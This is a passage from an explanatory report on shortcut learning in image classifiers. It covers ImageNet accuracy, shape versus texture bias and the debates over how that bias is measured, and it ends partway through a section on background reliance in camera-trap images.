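# Shortcut learning and natural distribution shift in image classifiers

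## What ImageNet accuracy measures and what a shortcut is

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one category from a fixed list, such as "goldfish" or "school bus". Most classifiers since 2012 have been neural networks, which are layered mathematical functions with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets these weights using labelled examples. Throughout the 2010s researchers ranked these networks by their accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In 2015 a team at Microsoft reported an error rate below the best human figure then available.

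Between 2018 and 2020, several groups argued that a weakness in image classifiers didn't show up in such scores. Many networks relied on surface texture or on the background of a photograph, and their accuracy dropped on new photographs and on drawings. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) grouped these failures under the term "shortcut learning". It defines a shortcut as a decision rule that works on data like the training data but fails when conditions change. From 2021 on, networks first trained on hundreds of millions of captioned web images did much better on the tests on which earlier networks had done poorly, which reopened the question of what had caused the weakness.

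### The ImageNet task

In August 2014, the full ImageNet collection held 14,197,122 images under 21,841 headings from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. The benchmark is a smaller part of that collection. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the annual competition that began in 2010 and fixed a list of 1,000 categories, or classes. From 2012, its data consisted of 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images (50 per class) and 100,000 test images whose labels the organisers kept secret. Because the test labels are hidden, most papers report accuracy on the validation images, and "ImageNet accuracy" usually means that number.

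The organisers found candidate pictures by searching image search engines for the names of each class, including in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. They then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to confirm that each picture showed the object. A manual check of 1,500 test images found only five labelling errors. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) points out that the instructions to workers limited the selection to "photos only, no painting, no drawings".

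Each image carries exactly one label, although many show several objects. A picture with the label "strawberry" may also contain an apple, and no algorithm can know which of the two the labeller had in mind. The organisers therefore let each program name five classes per image and counted the image as correct if any of the five matched. This is top-5 accuracy. For $N$ images, where image $i$ has the true class $C_i$ and the program answers $c_{i1},\dots,c_{i5}$, the corresponding error is

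$$\text{top-5 error} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_{j} d(c_{ij}, C_i),$$

with $d=0$ for a match and $d=1$ otherwise. Top-1 accuracy counts only the answer in which the program has the highest confidence. The two numbers can lie far apart. The best single network in the 2015 Microsoft work had a top-5 error of 5.71% on the validation images and a top-1 error of 21.59%. The competition used top-5; work on robustness mostly uses top-1.

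### How a network learns to pick labels

The network outputs 1,000 probabilities for each image, one per class. Training starts from random weights. For each small batch of training images, a loss function scores the network's probabilities against the correct labels, and an optimiser shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The usual loss is cross-entropy, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gave to the correct class. It is 0.69 at $p=0.5$ and 0.01 at $p=0.99$. The Microsoft team made about 80 passes through the training set, which took three to four weeks on four graphics processors for its larger models. No one specifies which property of a picture makes it a goldfish, so the network has only the labels to guide it.

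Two kinds of network appear often in this literature, convolutional networks and vision transformers. A convolutional network slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image and applies the same filter at every position. Because the layers are stacked, filters in later layers respond to larger regions of the image. ResNet-50, a convolutional network with fifty layers, became the usual reference model. The newer vision transformer, described by Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), cuts an image into square patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers with a marker for its position, and feeds the sequence to a transformer, the design behind modern language models. An image 224 pixels on a side yields 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, and at each layer every patch can draw on information from all the others. A vision transformer has to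 learn from data nearly all of the neighbourhood structure that is built into a convolutional network. When trained on ImageNet alone, vision transformers scored a few points below ResNets of comparable size, and overtook them only after pretraining on far larger datasets.

A third ingredient concerns the training data and the task more than the network. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet to pick out which caption belongs to which image. After training, CLIP can classify images into any set of classes given only the class names, without labelled examples of the new task. This is called zero-shot classification.

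### The report of better-than-human accuracy

According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the winning top-5 error in the competition fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 16.4% in 2012, when the convolutional network AlexNet won, and to 6.7% in 2014. In February 2015, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) reported 4.94% on the test set, compared with a human error of 5.1%. This result came before ResNet won later that year with 3.57%, though the textbook credits ResNet as the first to beat the human figure.

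The human error rate of 5.1% comes from one person, who practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500 test images in an interface that showed 13 example pictures for each class. A second annotator, who practised on only 100 images, labelled 258 and got 12.0% wrong. The standard error of the first annotator's rate is about 0.6 points, several times the 0.16-point difference between that rate and the network's lower one. The comparison therefore shows that the network was roughly as accurate as one diligent labeller.

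The comparison is also peculiar because the human and the model made different kinds of mistakes. Russakovsky and colleagues sorted their main annotator's errors and found that 37% came from fine distinctions, such as those among the 120 dog breeds on the list, and 24% from not realising that the right class was on the list. GoogLeNet, the 2014 winner, struggled with small or thin objects, photo filters, and objects in paintings, sketches or toy form. The annotator made no errors on small objects or abstract depictions. Russakovsky and colleagues cautioned that their result did not show machine vision to be better than human vision in general, and that machines still failed on everyday objects in cases that people find trivial.

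### Why a test on similar images cannot settle the matter

A test set stands in for all the images a classifier might later have to work on. Almost all evaluation in machine learning assumes that low error on the test set implies low error on future examples from the same distribution, meaning the same source and selection process, as Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) state in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* ImageNet fits this pattern closely because its organisers gathered the validation and test images together, using the procedure that had produced the training images, and split them at random into the two sets. Such a same-distribution test, also called i.i.d. testing (for "independent and identically distributed"), is good at catching a network that has merely memorised its training images.

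Accuracy does not show which rule a network has learned. Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated this by training a plain network with three fully connected layers to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left, and moons in the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers broke the link between position and category. It had learned to classify the objects by their position instead of their shape.

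Such a network can easily express the location rule. Every pixel has its own weight, so if the weights are positive in the top right and bottom left quarters and negative in the other two, the sign of the sum gives the answer. The shape rule requires comparing pixels wherever the object is. A third rule, counting white pixels, would also have worked because the moons were smaller than the stars.

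Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules by how far they generalize. The examples below are theirs, except the one for overfitting, which was added for this report.

| Kind of rule | Training images | Same-distribution test | Test under changed conditions | Stars and moons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-solution | fails | fails | fails | Answer "star" whenever there is a white pixel |
| Overfitting solution | works | fails | fails | Store each training picture with its label |
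| Shortcut | works | works | fails | Go by position |
| Intended solution | works | works | works | Go by shape |

The trouble lies between the last two rows, where every column but one is identical. A little arithmetic shows why a bigger test set is no remedy. Let $s$ be the intended rule and $t$ the shortcut. Their scores can differ only on images where their answers differ, so for any distribution $D$ of images

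$$|\mathrm{acc}_D(s) - \mathrm{acc}_D(t)| \le P_D\big(s(x) \neq t(x)\big).$$

In the training arrangement the two rules always give the same answer, so the right-hand side is zero. Testing on a million more pictures from the same source would measure the score more precisely, but the two rules would still tie. If positions are assigned at random, the rules give different answers on half the pictures, and their scores differ. In real photographs a shortcut is seldom perfectly linked to a label, so relying on it usually lowers accuracy somewhat on an ordinary test, but a small drop in accuracy does not show which rule a classifier used.

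The same example raises two complications. First, placing the shapes at random positions defeats the location rule but not the pixel-count rule, because moons are still smaller than stars. Testing for the pixel-count rule would require varying size as well, so passing a single changed test rules out only some shortcuts. Second, Geirhos and colleagues concede that which solution counts as intended depends on who is judging, and that nobody can write down the intended solution to a complex problem (if they could, they would not need machine learning). Calling a rule a shortcut is therefore partly a claim about what people wanted from the classifier.

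### Two sources of shortcuts

Geirhos and colleagues trace shortcuts to two sources. One is the data, which offer "shortcut opportunities", regularities that allow a solution other than the intended one. For example, a network detected pneumonia well on X-ray scans from a number of hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and much of its accuracy came from combining this with the hospital's pneumonia rate. A link between a feature and a label that holds in one dataset but is not part of what the label means is a spurious correlation. Spurious correlations can arise without anyone making a mistake. Cows do usually stand on grass, so Geirhos and colleagues did not expect larger datasets to eliminate shortcut opportunities.

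The other source is the training objective, which a network can satisfy with any sufficient feature. Under cross-entropy, if position alone already brings the probability of the right label to 0.99, the loss on that picture is about 0.01, and learning about shape as well could lower it by no more than that. By the same argument, a network trained on photographs may rely on texture where texture is enough and leave shape largely unused. As an extreme example, Geirhos and colleagues cite networks whose decisions depended on a single predictive pixel.

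Which sufficient feature a network learns also depends on the architecture and the optimiser. Common optimisers favour simple functions. The paper says that a convolutional network could not have used the location shortcut because it applies the same filters everywhere, but elsewhere makes the weaker and safer claim that convolutions make location harder to use. A convolutional network could still have used the pixel count.

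### Natural and synthetic shift

If similar images cannot separate the rules, the test images have to change, through either a synthetic or a natural distribution shift. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, call a shift synthetic when someone has modified existing images specifically to test robustness. Examples include noise, blur, simulated fog, style transfer (repainting a picture with the texture of another), and ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption to the standard test images. A shift is natural when the test set consists only of unmodified images that someone collected differently.

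Synthetic changes are exactly defined, and researchers can apply them to any picture. Natural changes mix differences in lighting, scene and type of object in proportions that nobody controls, but they are closer to what a classifier encounters in use. "Natural" here means unedited, so a cartoon counts if nobody altered it for the test.

Five natural test sets that share classes with ImageNet, the ImageNet variants, carry most of the evidence:

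- ImageNetV2: 10,000 new photographs that Recht and colleagues gathered by repeating the original collection process as closely as they could.
- ImageNet-R: 30,000 artistic renditions, such as cartoons, of objects from 200 classes, which *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020) introduced.
- ImageNet-Sketch: sketch-like images for all 1,000 classes, on the scale of the validation set, from Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*.
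- ImageNet-A: 7,500 unmodified photographs from 200 classes, which Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, kept because ResNet-50 got them wrong.
- ObjectNet: photographs by crowd workers with controlled backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints, as *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021) describes them; 113 of its classes overlap with ImageNet.

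Three of the five test sets cover only some of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. To judge a network's score on these sets fairly, researchers have to compare it with the network's ImageNet accuracy on the same classes, which is often well above its accuracy on all 1,000.

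## Texture and shape

In an ordinary photograph of a cat, the outline and the fur indicate the same label, so, as with the stars and moons, an ordinary test cannot show which of the two a network uses. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (a CNN is a convolutional neural network), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) separated the two cues by giving objects from one class the surface of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labeled a plain photograph of the cat "tabby cat", with a probability of 71.1%. Its top answer for the cat with elephant skin, which people still saw as a cat, was "Indian elephant", at 63.9%, followed by a lemur and a black swan.

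Geirhos and colleagues proposed that convolutional networks rely more on texture than on an object's global shape. This went against the usual account, in which early layers detect edges, later layers combine edges into parts such as wheels, and the last layers combine parts into whole objects.

### Making cue-conflict images

The source images were 160 photographs of objects on a white background, ten for each of 16 everyday categories such as bear, bottle and car, and 48 texture images, three per category. Animal textures were usually patches of skin or fur that filled the frame, while textures for manufactured objects were often pictures of many copies of the object, such as bottles side by side. The researchers kept only source images that all four tested networks classified correctly.

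They then combined the two kinds of image by style transfer, which itself uses a trained network. The algorithm passes the object photograph through the network and records the responses of a deep layer, which stand for the content. It passes the texture image through the same network and records, for several layers, how strongly each pair of filters responds together. If $F_{ik}$ is the response of filter $i$ at position $k$, this record is the Gram matrix

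$$G_{ij} = \sum_k F_{ik}F_{jk}.$$

Because the sum runs over all positions, the matrix records which local patterns occur together but not where in the image they occur. The algorithm then gradually adjusts the pixels of a new image until its deep responses resemble those of the object and its Gram matrices resemble those of the texture. The result is a cue-conflict image. Geirhos and colleagues made 1,280 of them, 80 per category.

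Human observers saw each image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern that cut short visual processing. They then had 1.5 seconds to click one of 16 category icons. The researchers gave instructions that favoured neither texture nor shape, and told observers that there was no right or wrong answer. For the networks, the researchers mapped the 1,000 ImageNet classes onto the same 16 categories, so that "tabby cat" counted as "cat".

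Shape bias is the share of shape answers among the answers that match either cue:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_{\text{shape}}}{n_{\text{shape}} + n_{\text{texture}}}.$$

*The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) reports that, out of every 100 cue-conflict images, a ResNet-50 classified about 12 by shape, about 48 by texture, and about 40 as some other category. Its shape bias is therefore 12/(12 + 48), or 20%, because the calculation excludes answers that match neither cue.

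### What the first experiments found

Geirhos and colleagues collected 48,560 answers from 97 observers over nine experiments. When people's answers to the cue-conflict images matched either the shape or the texture, they matched the shape 95.9% of the time. The figure was 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16, another convolutional network. The researchers noted that a substantial fraction of the images seemed hard for both people and networks to recognise.

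Simpler tests supported the same conclusion. Networks and people did equally well on greyscale photographs, but the networks did far worse than people on black silhouettes, and the gap was wider still on edge drawings. However, a network trained only on photographs may fail on drawings because they are unfamiliar, whatever cue it uses, so the researchers wanted images with conflicting cues that still had the statistics of natural pictures.

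Other work had already suggested that texture could be enough for ImageNet. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built networks called BagNets that cannot use global shape at all. They took a ResNet-50 and replaced many of its 3×3 filters with 1×1 filters, so that no unit in the last layer responds to more than a small square of the image, 9, 17 or 33 pixels on a side. (The whole image is 224 pixels wide.) The network scores every patch separately for every class and averages the scores. With $P$ patches $x_p$, local features $\phi$ and class weights $w_c$, the score for class $c$ is

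$$\text{score}_c(x) = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P} w_c\cdot\phi(x_p).$$

Averaging evidence across an image discards the position of each feature. Brendel and Bethge give the example that five unconnected wheels would provide more evidence for "bike" than a normal photograph of a bicycle.

This model reached a top-5 accuracy of 87.6% on ImageNet with 33-pixel patches and 80.5%, about the level of AlexNet, with 17-pixel patches. Its patch scores show that the most useful patches for identifying a tench, a large fish, often contained fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera.

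A network can classify ImageNet images from patches alone, but this does not prove that ordinary networks do. Brendel and Bethge tested VGG-16 on images whose parts had been scrambled by an algorithm that preserved local statistics, and its accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%. They also masked several parts of an image, separately and together. In VGG-16, the effects of masks more than about 30 pixels apart added up, as they would in a BagNet. The effects interacted more in deeper networks, so VGG-16 behaves more like a bag-of-patches model than ResNet-50 does.

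Geirhos and colleagues reasoned that if local patches suffice for ImageNet, removing local clues from the training data should change what a network learns. They created Stylized-ImageNet by repainting every ImageNet image in the style of a painting drawn at random from a collection of 79,434, so that style was unrelated to the label. The BagNet with 9-pixel patches had a top-5 accuracy of 70.0% on ImageNet but only 10.0% when trained and tested on the stylized images, where an ordinary ResNet-50 reached 79.0%. Training on Stylized-ImageNet raised the ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%. The researchers used different style-transfer methods for the training images and the images that tested shape bias, so familiarity with one technique could not explain the increase.

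The network trained on stylized images also worked on photographs, with a top-5 accuracy of 82.6% on ordinary ImageNet without further training, while a network trained on ordinary ImageNet reached 16.4% on the stylized version. But its top-1 accuracy on photographs was 60.2%, compared with 76.1% for the standard network. Training on both sets and then fine-tuning on ImageNet closed that gap, giving 76.7%.

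### Architecture or training data

Training on Stylized-ImageNet showed that a convolutional network can learn to use shape. Hermann and colleagues tested whether such networks learn shape less easily than texture by training AlexNet and ResNet-50 on ambiguous images, with either the shape or the texture as the correct label. The cleanest case used figures from psychology in which a large letter is made of many small copies of another letter, so shape and texture come from the same alphabet and differ only in scale. Both networks learned the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, and AlexNet learned it with less data. The convolutional design alone therefore does not explain the texture bias.

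Much of the texture bias came from data augmentation, which randomly alters training images to make them more varied. The standard recipe cuts out a random part of each photograph, sometimes as little as 8% of its area, and enlarges it. A crop that small often shows an animal's fur but not its outline. When Hermann and colleagues used a fixed central crop, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%, though its ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6% to 70.7%. Keeping random crops and adding colour distortion, blur and noise brought the shape bias to 36.1% with almost no loss of accuracy. With larger crops, stronger distortion and longer training as well, it reached 62.2%, at an ImageNet accuracy of 71.1%. In this case the network did use shape more, as its shape answers rose from 11.7% to 38.3% of all images while its texture answers fell from 48.4% to 23.3%. It also did better on ImageNet-Sketch.

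Changing the architecture or the training objective had smaller effects, and with the standard recipe every variant still answered mostly by texture. Hermann and colleagues could also extract more shape information from the networks' later layers than the networks' answers reflected. In *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) took a network trained on ordinary photographs and used stylized images to retrain only the few parameters that rescale its filters' outputs, keeping the filters fixed. Its shape answers rose from 63 to 130 out of 400. Before retraining, the network already had features that respond to shape but gave them little weight.

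Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, first trained a ResNet-50 on images as a newborn would see them, blurred, low in contrast and weak in colour. They then gradually increased the images' sharpness, contrast and colour to match the measured development of human sight up to the age of 25. On a set of 1.5 million photographs, the variant that most favoured shape reached a shape bias of 90%, against 34% for the same network with normal training. A milder variant reached 70% and was slightly more accurate than the normal network on ordinary images. Most of the effect came from contrast, which gave a shape bias of 73% when developed alone, compared with 41% for sharpness alone.

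### Shape bias and robustness

Geirhos and colleagues also found that their ResNet-50 trained on stylized images was more accurate than the standard one under noise, changes of contrast, and every other distortion they tried except blur, even though it had not been trained on any of them. They attributed this robustness to the network's shape-based representation.

However, stylizing images both removes texture as a clue and exposes the network to a much greater variety of appearances. Mummadi and colleagues separated these effects by training on edge maps, line images that keep a photograph's contours and drop its texture without adding any variety of style. They trained ResNet-18 networks on several kinds of image from 20 ImageNet classes and tested them on the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C. Every network below except the first also trained on ordinary photographs in a second stage. The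 answer counts are for 100 cue-conflict images, and the shape bias is calculated from them.

| Training images | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 11 | 39 | 22% | 64.7% |
| Stylized photographs | 34 | 2 | 94% | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75% | 62.0% |
| Stylized edge maps | 55 | 6 | 90% | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then stylized photographs | 62 | 5 | 93% | 71.6% |
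| Stylized edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 63% | 79.0% |

The edge-map network gave four times as many shape answers as the ordinary one but was slightly worse on corrupted images. The most robust network, trained on the blend, had a modest shape bias. Mummadi and colleagues concluded that varied styles make the network robust and that shape bias is a byproduct. They describe the edge-map network as more shape-biased than the one trained on stylized photographs. It did give more shape answers, but the stylized network had the higher ratio, 94% to 75%. Their conclusion holds on either measure, since neither rises and falls with accuracy.

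A second case is adversarial training, in which a network learns from images with tiny changes chosen to make it fail. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) found that stronger adversarial training raised the shape bias of a ResNet-50 and lowered its accuracy on randomly degraded images. Rotating the images by 90 degrees cut accuracy by 50%. These changes are all synthetic, and Taori and colleagues found that robustness to synthetic changes seldom carries over to natural shifts.

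### Shape bias in larger models

Geirhos and colleagues (2021) compared 52 networks with 90 human observers. Vision transformers had a higher shape bias than most standard convolutional networks, but no network matched the human level. *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021) also reports a higher shape bias for a vision transformer than for a ResNet, but finds that the ResNet's mistakes were more human-like over all their errors. Shape bias counts only the answers that match either the shape or the texture, so it leaves out most of the ways a classifier can be wrong.

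Models trained on captioned web images rely even more on shape. According to *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (2023), CLIP training raised shape bias by 7% and 12% over supervised training in the two architectures it compares. The largest increase came with ViT-22B, the vision transformer introduced in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023). One version, trained on four billion images, reached a shape bias of 87%, compared with 42% for a much smaller vision transformer trained on about 14 million images.

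Those two figures come from *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* (Jaini, Clark and Geirhos, 2023), which reports still higher values for text-to-image generators used as classifiers. To classify an image, a diffusion model such as Imagen or Stable Diffusion adds random noise to it, then tries to remove the noise under the prompt "A bad photo of a bear", then again with "bicycle" in place of "bear", and so on for each class. It chooses the class whose reconstruction is closest to the original. Shape bias was 99% for Imagen, 93% for Stable Diffusion and 92% for Parti, a generator of another type, compared with 92% to 99% for individual humans. Lu and colleagues later described their 90–94% as the strongest reliance on shape reported to date, which is true only if such generators are excluded.

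| Classifier | Shape bias | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Humans (average) | 96% | Geirhos and colleagues, 2018 |
| VGG-16 | 17% | same |
| ResNet-50 | 22% | same |
| GoogLeNet | 31% | same |
| AlexNet | 43% | same |
| ResNet-50, Stylized-ImageNet | 81% | same |
| ResNet-50, strong augmentation | 62% | Hermann and colleagues |
| ResNet-50, developmental training | 90% | Lu and colleagues |
| ViT-L, about 14 million images | 42% | Jaini and colleagues |
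| CLIP, 80 prompts | 57% | same |
| CLIP, one prompt | 80% | same |
| ViT-22B, four billion images | 87% | same |
| Parti | 92% | same |
| Stable Diffusion | 93% | same |
| Imagen | 99% | same |

Small differences in shape bias between papers mean little. Hermann and colleagues measured 28% for an AlexNet with the usual random crops, 15 points below the value in the table. The wording of the labels can also change shape bias. In the two CLIP rows, averaging over 80 phrasings of the text that names each class, instead of using one, lowered shape bias from 80% to 57% and raised accuracy on the 17 sets of altered images from 55% to 71%.

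The generators fit the pattern too. Imagen had a much higher shape bias than the smaller vision transformer (99% against 42%) but slightly lower accuracy on the altered images (71% against 73%). Jaini and colleagues suspected that learning to remove noise makes a model rely more on an image's coarse structure than on its fine detail. When they added the same sort of noise to a ResNet-50's training images, its shape bias rose from 21% to 57% and its accuracy on the altered images rose by one percentage point. When they also added the noise at test time, shape bias rose to 78% and accuracy fell to 43%.

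Evidence on chatbots that accept images is mixed. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) found that vision-language models use shape in a more human-like way, according to Burgert and colleagues. Lu and colleagues tested several vision-language models on scenes whose elements together form an abstract shape, which people recognise easily. GPT-4o named the hidden shape in 15% of cases, Gemini 2.0 Flash in 21% and Llama 4 Scout in 12%, even when the prompt told them to look for it. The ResNet-50 with developmental training got 36%. A ResNet-50 trained on stylized images got only 14% despite its high shape bias, which raises the question of what a high shape bias measures.

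### Objections to the measure

Shape bias is a ratio, so it can rise either because a network answers by shape more often or because it answers by texture less often. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a network that answers by shape on 8% of images and by texture on 2%. Its shape bias is 80%, the same as that of a network that answers by shape on 80% and by texture on 20%. *FlexiViT* (2022) had already reported that vision transformers cutting the image into larger patches had a higher shape bias, mainly because they had become worse at recognising texture.

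Kim and colleagues also found problems with the images. They asked 88 people to name the shape or the texture in a sample of them and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. Agreement was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture, so people often could not tell what the texture was meant to be. Convolutional networks trained on ImageNet also had trouble, giving the shape class on 4% of the images and the texture class on 21%, on average, when all 1,000 ImageNet classes were allowed. When the researchers restricted the labels, as the usual evaluation does, the averages were 20% and 30%. Those averages would give a shape bias of 16% with all labels and 40% with the restricted list, so the choice of labels, which has nothing to do with vision, makes a large difference.

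The most direct challenge came from Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They raised three objections to the 2018 design:

- The texture is not pure. It carries colour and pieces of local shape, so a chair "texture" may contain recognisable parts of chairs.
- Style transfer spreads the texture over the background as well as the object. A convolutional network pools evidence from all positions and therefore receives more texture evidence than shape evidence.
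- Human participants answered by clicking on icons that showed silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape when they were unsure.

The icons may have nudged people somewhat, but they are unlikely to fully explain the human result, a 95.9% share under neutral instructions. The uneven spread of texture is the more serious flaw, because it could produce a texture answer in a network with no preference for texture or shape.

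### Suppressing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues also thought that putting cues in conflict was the wrong way to test reliance on them. A network may follow the more conspicuous cue yet still depend heavily on the other. They instead suppressed one cue at a time in 800 ordinary photographs from 16 categories and measured the remaining accuracy. They disrupted global shape by cutting each image into a 3×3 grid and shuffling the pieces, and local shape, meaning the form of parts, by doing the same with a 6×6 grid. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces while keeping edges, and removed colour by converting the images to greyscale. Twenty people did the same task, this time choosing from written category names, with a button for "not clear". The table gives accuracy on the altered images as a share of accuracy on the originals.

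| Classifier | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2 (2023 convolutional design) | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| ViT | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP (ViT) | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

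Reducing texture left ResNet-50 with 80% of its accuracy, while disrupting local shape left it with 28%, which suggests that it did not depend mainly on texture. Humans kept 76% of their accuracy when local shape was disrupted. Burgert and colleagues concluded that convolutional networks depend mostly on local shape, and that better training greatly reduces this dependence. CLIP's pattern of results was the closest to that of humans.

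Two features of the method weaken the inference. By the researchers' measurements, the smoothing filter left about half of the fine variation they used to gauge texture, so the 80% is accuracy with reduced texture rather than with none. Stronger blurring would have removed more, but it also damaged the outlines. The 6×6 shuffle, by contrast, destroys more than part shapes. Each piece is about 37 pixels wide, so all but about one in fifty of the possible 33-pixel windows on the shuffled image straddle a cut. Even a BagNet, which ignores arrangement, would therefore receive mostly windows unlike any in its training data. The drop to 28% shows that ResNet-50 depends on intact local patterns of roughly this size, but it is weaker evidence that those patterns are shapes. Burgert and colleagues list leftover texture and block artefacts among their limitations.

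Kim and colleagues built a replacement test that presents each cue separately. They chose ten classes that people know by shape, such as hourglass, and ten that people know by texture, such as strawberry, and made images that show only the relevant cue. They scored each network by how high it ranked the right label among all 1,000. On this test, ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49, or roughly balanced, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. Adversarial training, which raises shape bias on the older test, did not make networks better at recognising either cue. OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, showed a clear shape preference that the older test had mostly missed. Separating the cues avoids images that nobody can read, but the new score doesn't measure which cue decides the answer when both are present.

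In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) avoided both the ratio and the separate cues. They used an image generator to make pairs of pictures from the same 16 square tiles, so that only the arrangement distinguishes, for example, a wolf from an elephant. A network scores only if it classifies both pictures in a pair correctly, so with nine categories chance is about 1%. BagNets stayed near chance. Across 86 models, scores correlated moderately with shape bias ($r = 0.64$), but stylized training and adversarial training, which greatly raise shape bias, barely changed the new score.

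The score did depend on how a model was trained. A vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels scored 24%. SigLIP, which was similar in size and ImageNet accuracy but had learned from images paired with text, scored 78%. DINOv2, which learns from images without labels, also scored near the top, and the best models approached the human score. When the researchers limited each patch in a DINOv2 model to using patches within one or two steps of it, the model's score collapsed in the middle layers, so the model does combine distant parts of the picture.

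### What is left of the texture claim

Independent groups keep finding that a standard ResNet-50 gives the texture answer on about four in five of the cue-conflict images that it assigns to either cue, but the inference from this result to ordinary photographs has not held up. Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026) illustrate how researchers now handle this in *The Shape of Events*. They trained a network with guidance from event cameras, which record only changes in brightness and so mostly pick up edges, and its shape bias moved close to the human range. Citing Burgert and colleagues, they describe this as a shift in preference towards shape and do not claim that the network relies less on texture.

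Part of the remaining dispute is over the definition of texture. The 2018 paper defined it as an image region whose statistics are the same everywhere, which could contain small shapes, as a crowd of bottles does. Burgert and colleagues use the word only for repetitive patterns and fine surface detail, and count the form of parts as local shape. A ResNet-50 that recognises a bottle by the curve of its neck uses local shape under their definition, and something close to texture under the older one. Under both definitions the network relies on local evidence, which is the best-supported part of the original claim. BagNets reach high accuracy from patches, a 6×6 shuffle severely degrades a conventionally trained ResNet-50, and a transformer trained on ImageNet labels fails most of the anagrams.

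The texture bias reported in 2018 also reflects training on ImageNet more than the use of CNNs. Burgert and colleagues trained the same ResNet-50 design on medical images and found that its performance fell most when they removed colour. The network relied more on texture when trained on aerial and satellite photographs, where classes such as fields and housing look like patterns, than when trained on everyday photographs.

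Texture can also be a useful cue. Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026), in *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, compared a standard convolutional network with a version modified to favour shape, retraining only the last layer for each task. The modified network was more accurate on sketches (57.6% against 54.5%) and silhouettes (95.0% against 92.9%). On photographs of dog breeds, many of which share an outline and differ in their coats, its accuracy was 45.0%, against 71.5% for the standard network.

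## Reliance on the background

Unlike texture and shape, the background is not part of the object, but it often predicts the label because people tend to photograph polar bears on snow and tench in anglers' hands.

### Camera traps in familiar and new places

Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, used camera-trap pictures to measure how much a change of location affects image classifiers. Biologists fix these cameras in place in the wild, so each camera's background hardly changes between pictures. Heat or motion triggers the cameras, so no photographer chooses the framing. The dataset has 57,868 images from 20 locations in the American Southwest, sorted into 15 classes such as coyote, bobcat and bird. Because the locations are all in one region, they have similar animals and plants.

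The researchers trained Inception-v3, a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet, on pictures from ten locations. They then tested it on pictures taken at those locations on other days and at nine new locations. Its error rate was 19.1% at the familiar locations and 41.0% at the new ones. Training on more pictures from the same locations helped only a little. When the researchers used a quarter, half and all of the images from each location, accuracy on cropped images of animals from the new locations was 80.6%, 83.0% and 83.4%.

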